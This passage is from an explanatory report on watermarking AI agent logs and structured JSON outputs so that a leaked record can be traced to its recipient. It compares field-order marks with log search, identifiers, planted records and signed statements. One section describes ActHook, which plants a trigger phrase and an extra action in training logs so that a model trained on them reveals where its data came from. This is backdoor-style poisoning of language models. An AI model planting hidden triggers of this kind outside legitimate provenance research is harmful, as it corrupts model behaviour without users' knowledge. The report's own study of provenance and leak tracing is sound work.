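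AgentAnchor addresses a different threat, in which someone studies an owner's logs and learns to imitate the watermark. In a test by Rahaman and colleagues, an attacker used 200 marked logs as a guide to alter 50 unmarked ones. With step keys similar to AgentMark's, 17 of the 50 forgeries passed as the owner's. When the key also included a new identifier for each session, only one passed.

A fixed field order has the same weakness as a recurring step key. Anyone who sees another customer's record can copy its field order without knowing the secret key.

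AgentAnchor often fails when steps are deleted from a single log. After Rahaman and colleagues erased 30% of the steps, the verifier detected the claimed owner in 13 of 50 logs, down from 46. Without a claimed owner to test, the verifier identified the right owner in 37 complete logs but in none of the damaged ones. When they combined the damaged logs in groups of five, the verifier identified the right owner for eight of ten groups. Removing the session identifier from the logs defeated the scheme completely.

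The watermark in *LoRo-Mark* (2026) appears only when the owner sends an authenticated request to test a suspicious service. Ordinary requests stay unmarked, which avoids any effect on normal use, but a log leaked by an ordinary customer would contain no mark.

### Marks that persist in a trained model

AgentWM and ActHook are meant for cases where a competitor trains a model on the leaked data instead of publishing it. AgentWM makes the agent prefer certain sequences of tool calls over others that do the same job, so a model trained to imitate the agent picks up those preferences. Wang, Li and colleagues report that attackers could not remove the watermark without severely damaging the imitating model.

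ActHook marks a set of logs before its owner releases it. In 5% of the logs, Meng and colleagues inserted a harmless extra action, such as checking that a file exists after creating it, and added a neutral phrase, such as "It is an interesting question," to the user's request. A model trained on these logs tends to perform the extra action when it sees the phrase. The owner can test whether a model was trained on the logs by asking it the same questions with and without the phrase.

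Nobody in these studies trained a model on records with a marked field order. The closest evidence comes from CodeMark, an older method for marking code that Meng and colleagues used as a comparison. In the marked logs of agents that write Python, they added `flush=True` to every `print` command. Like reordering arguments, this changes how the agent writes an action but not what the action achieves.

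The trained models hardly learned it. The table shows how well each test distinguished marked from unmarked models, averaged over three sets of logs. A score of 50 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

| Mark | Detection score |
|---|---|
| ActHook, extra action that fits anywhere | 97.8 |
| ActHook, extra action that depends on the previous one | 90.8 |
| CodeMark, change in how the agent writes an action | 55.5 |

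Doubling the share of marked logs to 10% did not help CodeMark much. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the model's lack of uncertainty within an action. Once the model has started to print something, the tokens that follow are already predictable, and a small number of unusual examples doesn't change that. The model's output is less certain at the start of an action, so it learns a new pattern more easily there.

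This suggests that a field-order mark in a few records would not persist. But a provider would normally mark every record a customer receives, and a model that has seen the fields in only one order may well learn to write them that way. CodeMark's results don't settle this, because it tested whether a secret phrase triggers a rare change, not whether a model copies a pattern present in all its examples.

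Even if a model learned the order, the provider might not be able to see it. An interface with structured outputs will usually make the model follow the order in the schema, whatever it learned in training. The competitor may also have sorted the records before training or mixed them with data from other sources. To find out whether the mark persists, researchers could train several models on the same records in different field orders and let each write JSON without a schema.

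## When would an order watermark help trace a leaked response to its recipient?

An order watermark is useful mainly when many customers received exactly the same content, or when the provider is not allowed to keep copies of what it sent. Otherwise the provider can usually find the source of a leak by searching its log.

### Searching the log

The log has to store each response with the name of the customer who received it. Suppose a law firm has a model summarise a contract, and the answer is a JSON object with a 200-word `summary` field. Another customer is very unlikely to have received the same 200 words, so if the object turns up on a public website, searching the log for that text identifies the law firm. The search compares values, so it still works after someone sorts the fields. It also works after heavy deletion, because a single distinctive sentence may be enough. Storage is cheap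 too, since a billion one-kilobyte responses take up only a terabyte.

*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (Song and Shahabi, 2025) uses a log of this kind as the standard for judging watermarks. Its "ledger" contains every prompt and response, and the provider may add entries but never change old ones. Under the paper's strictest rule, a text belongs to the provider only if it appears word for word in a logged response. The watermark isn't robust enough if the detector misses a text that is in the ledger, and any mark the detector finds in a text outside the ledger is a false alarm.

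This rule shows only whether a text came from the provider. To find the recipient, the provider would have to add a customer's name to each ledger entry. Even with a perfect ledger, the provider couldn't distinguish between two customers who received the same text.

### When the log isn't enough

Suppose a research company has a model write a structured profile of Nordlys, the company in the earlier example, and sends the same JSON to the AI agents of twenty subscribers. The log shows that all twenty received it, but dates may narrow the search. If the leaked profile has a phone number that changed in March, only subscribers who fetched it before then are suspects. If seven of them did, the log isn't enough to identify the source, but a different field order for each subscriber could show whose copy leaked.

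Customers can also receive identical content by coincidence. Thousands of people may ask about the weather in New York and get the same two-argument tool call. But outputs that match this often tend to be short, and short outputs have few possible orders. Order watermarks therefore suit longer records that a provider writes once and sends to many customers.

The other situation is when the provider isn't allowed to store responses. Suppose a software company uses a model to turn doctors' notes into structured records for thirty hospitals, and its contracts require it to delete every record after delivery. If a record leaks, the company has no stored copies to search. But if it ordered the fields with a keyed hash, it can test the leaked copy using only the secret key and a list of the hospitals. If eight fields are still in their original order, the chance that any of the other 29 hospitals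 also matches is less than one in a thousand.

European rules leave room for such contracts. The EU has a code of practice on marking AI-generated content, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In a draft from March, the European Commission (2026) proposed letting users control what a company logs and how long it keeps the logs, and ruled out any general duty to retain prompts. Logging is also optional in the final version, according to *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields.

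As a compromise, the software company could store a keyed hash of each value instead of the value itself. To check a leak, it would hash the leaked values and look for matches, which works even if someone has sorted the fields. But a strict contract may also forbid keeping a registry of hashes. Anyone with the secret key could work out short values, such as a blood group, by trying every possibility.

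### Other ways to mark the same record

Many APIs already give each response an identifier, and a tool call usually has one so that the application can match the result to the call. If the provider logs which customer received which identifier, it can trace a leak without storing any content. However, an application that saves a company record has little reason to save the identifier with it, and a leaker who notices a long random string can delete it.

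A provider can also plant a false record, such as an invented company that appears in only one customer's copy. This works for large collections but not for a single leaked record. If a table of 10,000 companies contains one false company and the leaker publishes a random tenth of the rows, the leak will include the false company only 10% of the time. With twenty false companies, it will include at least one 88% of the time. But an AI agent that relies on the table may waste time on companies that don't exist, or recommend one to a user.

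Watermarks that make small changes to values, like Agrawal and Kiernan's, survive deletion and sorting, but they suit measurements better than facts. For example, changing any of the five values in the Nordlys record would make that value wrong. Converting units, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, can also disturb these watermarks, though Halder and colleagues expect an unnecessary conversion to look suspicious.

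Spacing can carry a watermark without changing any values. JSON allows a space, or none, after each colon and comma. The Nordlys record has five colons and four commas, so spaces could distinguish 2^9 = 512 customers, compared with 120 for field order. But a program that reads the record and writes it again normally uses its own spacing. Python's default settings, for example, preserve the field order but not the original spaces. The provider could also vary number formats, writing 1998 as `1998.0` or `1.998e3`, but some programs would then treat the year as a decimal number and others would change it back.

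Finally, a provider could attach a signed statement that names the recipient. Nobody could alter the name without invalidating the signature, but a leaker could leave out the whole statement. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a similar weakness in Content Credentials, the signed labels that Anthropic attaches to files such as images. Converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the label. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, the EU code encourages companies to keep privacy-sensitive and business-sensitive information out of the signed data, which would often rule out a customer's name.

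The table compares these methods for the five-field Nordlys record, or for a table of such records where a method needs one:

| Method | Does the content change? | Customers it can separate | After deletion | After reformatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log search | No | Any number, if their content differs | Works if a distinctive value remains | Works |
| Field order | No | 120 | Weaker (three fields have 6 orders) | Survives Python's default settings but not sorting |
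| Identifier | Adds a field | Any number | Lost if that field is missing | Survives |
| Planted record | Adds a false record | Any number | Survives if the false record remains | Survives |
| Changed values | Yes | None safely in this record, but many in a table of measurements | Survives in the remaining values | Survives sorting but may not survive rounding |
| Spacing | No | 512 | Partly lost | Lost |
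| Signed statement | Adds a statement | Any number | No longer matches the record | Lost if the leaker leaves it out |

When many customers received the same record, field order is the only one of these methods that adds nothing to the record, changes no values and can survive a program that rewrites the JSON. A provider can also combine methods, for example by adding an identifier to trace careless leakers. If a leaker deleted the identifier, the field order might remain.

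### How strong is a match?

The strength of a match as evidence depends on how the provider found the customer. Suppose eight fields remain. If the provider suspected one customer for another reason and tested only that customer, a match is strong evidence. If it searched a million customers, about 25 innocent ones would match too, so without other evidence each matching customer would have only about a 4% chance of being the source. A provider that accuses someone should therefore disclose how many customers it tested and how many matched.

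Even a unique match identifies only the customer whose copy leaked. An employee, a hacker or another company's AI agent may have taken the record from that customer. The account may also be in a false name. Treblle, a company that sells software for monitoring APIs, reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A separate mark for each account would have identified the accounts but not the companies behind them.

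A leaker can also frame someone just by copying the field order from one of that person's records. This is much easier than forging a watermark in ordinary text, which requires learning a statistical pattern.

The provider can limit such framing by varying each customer's order from record to record. Someone who has seen the victim's copy of the Nordlys record can still frame the victim with that record, but learns nothing about the order of the victim's other records.

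The provider could frame a customer too, because it can write any record in any customer's order. An accused customer may therefore argue that one of the provider's employees leaked the record. Song and Shahabi point out that an unforgeable watermark would be strong evidence of origin. But they find that earlier work achieved only limited forms of unforgeability, which conflict with the robustness that a useful watermark needs. Field order can always be forged, since anyone can rearrange the fields of a JSON object.

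### Answering a challenge

If the customer disputes the accusation, the provider has to show how it read the mark. Li and Deng (2006) point out in *Publicly Verifiable Ownership Protection for Relational Databases* that an owner can publicly prove a mark based on a secret key only once, because the proof reveals the key and anyone can then remove the mark or add it to other data. A leaker could already remove a field-order mark by sorting the fields, so the main new danger is forgery, since anyone who learned the key could compute the order for every customer.

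A provider can reduce the damage from revealing keys by giving each customer a separate key and disclosing only the accused customer's. This shows that the leaked response matches that key, but doesn't rule out a match with another customer's. An independent expert could test the other keys in confidence.

The provider must also prove that it chose the key before the leak. Otherwise it could pick a suspect and try new keys until one matched that person to the leaked order. This would take about 120 attempts for a five-field record and about 3.6 million for a ten-field record. The ten-field search would require roughly ten million hashes, which a computer can calculate in seconds.

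Li and Deng's scheme suggests a remedy. It builds a watermark by copying the leading bits of selected values into a separate table, and anyone can check the watermark as often as they like. A trusted authority signs a dated certificate that links the owner to the watermark and the data. The scheme doesn't change the data, so it can show who owns the data but not which customer leaked it. But a provider could use the same kind of certificate for field order by having the authority sign and date a hash of all the customers' keys. The provider could later reveal a key and prove that the key hadn't changed.

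The provider also needs records of who received which data, when, and with which version of the marking software. It should save the leaked copy as plain text, so that no program sorts its fields.

### When customers compare their copies

Customers who compare their copies can see that the values are the same but the order differs. One customer with two accounts can do this alone. Halder and colleagues describe two ways to use several copies to hide a fingerprint. A mix-and-match attack combines rows from different copies, while a majority attack gives each bit the value it has in most of the copies.

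Mixing whole records from different copies does not hide a watermark in the field order. If two customers each contribute 500 records and leave the fields in place, a provider that tests every record separately can identify both of them. Customers could also put each pair of fields in the order that most of their copies use, but this majority attack doesn't always give a usable result. If three copies have the orders (a, b, c), (b, c, a) and (c, a, b), most of them put a before b, b before c, and c before a, and no single order can satisfy all three.

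Collusion-secure fingerprinting codes are sets of fingerprints that can still identify at least one culprit after several customers combine their copies. They rely on the marking assumption, which is that colluders change the mark only where their copies differ, because they can't tell that a mark is present where the copies agree. The designer chooses the fingerprints so that the unchanged parts still identify one of the colluders, provided the number of colluders doesn't exceed a set maximum. Raising that maximum requires much longer fingerprints.

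The two customers in the earlier example of a keyed hash show how this could apply to field order:

| Customer | Order received |
|---|---|
| A | city, phone, name, postcode, founded |
| B | name, founded, postcode, city, phone |

The five fields form ten pairs, and the two copies agree on the order of three. In both, city comes before phone, and name comes before postcode and founded. If A and B reversed only pairs on which their copies differ, they could produce only 20 of the 120 possible orders. An innocent customer's order would be among those 20 one time in six.

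But they can also sort the fields alphabetically, which puts founded before name even though both copies had name first. Reordering a JSON object changes none of its values, whereas random changes to the parts of a photograph or song that agree across copies would damage the content. The marking assumption therefore fails for field order, and a longer code doesn't help.

Planted records fit the assumption better. Twenty customers form 190 pairs, and the provider could invent one company for each pair and include it only in those two customers' copies. Each copy would then contain 19 invented companies. If two customers compared their copies and deleted every company that appeared in only one, the invented company they shared would remain and identify both.

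### What AI providers do now

No AI provider appears to have announced that it marks its responses through field order, either for each customer or in general. A company that did this would have good reason to keep it secret, because any customer who knew could remove the mark. The marks that providers have announced show that content came from their systems, not which customer received it.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the watermark carries no identifying information and cannot be traced to a person, organisation or chat. When several words would fit equally well, a secret key and the preceding few words determine which one Claude writes. Someone with the key can later estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved. The watermark applies to text that customers receive through the API, but is sparse where the output must be exact, as in much computer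 code.

In principle, a provider could make such a watermark identify the recipient by using a separate key for each customer. That could help with long text inside a JSON field, but not with a short value such as a postcode or a year.

Google has marked text from its Gemini models with the same general method since 2024, according to Bergmann's *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that OpenAI's watermarks mostly covered images and audio in August 2026. OpenAI has also used search instead of a mark. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) describes internal image and audio search tools that could trace a video to Sora, its video generator, which closed that April. OpenAI does not mention tracing a video to a user.

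European law gives providers little reason to mark tool calls. The AI Act requires them to make AI-generated content recognisable, but not to identify its recipient. According to Freshfields, the EU code calls for watermarks only in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. The Commission's guidelines go further and exclude source code and communication purely between machines, according to a summary by the law firm William Fry, *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026). A tool call that passes from a model to a program would usually fall under that exclusion.

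Customers may also object to being traced. Bergmann reports that after Anthropic announced its watermark, some users said they were cancelling Claude, and tools for removing the watermark spread quickly on GitHub, even though it does not identify anyone. A provider that marked each customer's copy would probably face stronger objections, unless it disclosed the practice in the contract and the customers had their own reasons to want leaks traced.
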